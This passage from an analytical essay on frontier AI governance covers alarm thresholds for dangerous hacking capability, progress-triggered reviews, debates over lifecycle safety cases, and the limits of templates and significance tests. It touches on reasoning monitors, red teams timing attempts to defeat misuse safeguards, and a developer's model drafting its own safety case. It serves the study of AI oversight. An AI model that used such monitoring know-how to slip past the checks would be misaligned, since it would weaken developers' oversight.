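The formula for review intervals that assumes changes arrive at random doesn't suit a steady trend like this one. It is more useful to calculate how much margin the company needs. If it assesses its models every T months and takes R months to respond,

alarm threshold = tolerance bound / 2^((T + R) / 3.6)

Suppose a company decides that a model with a time horizon of 100 hours or more on hacking tasks (an invented figure) would be dangerous without stronger safeguards, and that it needs a month to respond. Its alarm must then go off at 46 hours if it assesses models every three months, at 26 hours if every six months, and at 8 hours if every year. If models did as well on hacking as on METR's tasks, the best public ones would already have set off the 26-hour and 8-hour alarms.

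A yearly assessment can therefore be safe only if the company starts preparing stronger safeguards when its models reach about a twelfth of the dangerous level. Few companies would want to act that early, so frequent assessments are probably more practical. The Code calls for a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after an assessment, so a regulator could reasonably ask a company to show this calculation.

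A company could also tie reviews to progress instead of the calendar, for example by doing a new assessment whenever its best model's time horizon has doubled since the last one. Reviews would then come sooner if progress sped up. Google already allows for more frequent tests if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but it doesn't specify that rate. A company would still need to set a latest date for the next review, because time horizons get harder to measure as tasks get longer. If the longest task in a test takes a person 30 hours, the test can't show whether a model has reached a time horizon of 100 hours.

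### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Some safety engineers think frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that work on these cases rarely treats them as documents that last from the start of development until the system is retired. In an earlier paper, for example, Clymer and others apply a safety case to a "deployment window" and write little about how the developer trained the model.

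They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. They would want a frontier model's case to cover earlier decisions too, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read.

The objection is weaker for the period after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the cases they criticise include continuous monitoring. The misuse case also specifies who tests the safeguards, what limit applies and how soon the developer must respond, which is more than many conventional cases contain.

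It is stronger for the period before release, although developers have a reason to rely so much on tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, whereas engineers specify what an engine should do before they build it. Developers often can't trace a behaviour back to a decision they made, but a record of those decisions would still help with maintenance. For example, if a case depends on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and the next model's design makes its reasoning unreadable, an engineer with that record can see at once that the old evidence no longer applies.

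Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth having. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, while Bowen and others take British military standards to mean that testing can stop once there is one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, and that the British military keeps re-evaluating its equipment until it goes out of service. They describe the standards fairly, though the Nimrod case shows that practice can fall well short of them.

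Even people who want frequently updated cases doubt that the approach can scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists three obstacles: too much evidence arriving in real time, the difficulty of automatically rewriting an argument when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards and tools. It suggests that language models could draft the revisions for people to check, but notes that drafts in the studies it reviewed were often inaccurate without human review. Newer models probably write better drafts, but a developer that uses its own model to update that model's safety case needs an independent check.

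Herd and Heinemann's method is a partial answer because it automatically updates confidence in a claim as evidence arrives. However, they say it addresses only two of the four stages in the original cycle for dynamic safety cases: finding sources of uncertainty and analysing operational data. They also got the right answers from a simulator, but no comparable record exists of every harmful request that a chatbot has answered.

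The volume of data may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the misuse case has only 15 claims and the main quantity to monitor is how long the red team needs to defeat the safeguards. Several other claims rest on expert judgements about, for example, whether the harmful requests represent what attackers would ask for. Software can't refresh those judgements, so the time of a few specialists probably limits how often a company can update its case. The company should reserve that time before release, just as it reserves computing power for tests.

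Reusable templates could save specialists some work, but a badly worded one would spread the same mistake to many cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. It argues this partly by showing that the new version has no statistically significant decline from the previous version or an alternative system. With 100 test prompts for each version, an ordinary significance test would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10% more than half the time, and with fewer prompts it would miss it even more often. The template also requires indicators to stay within limits declared in advance. A developer that uses it should require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated margin and should also compare the new version with the original, as is done for medical devices.
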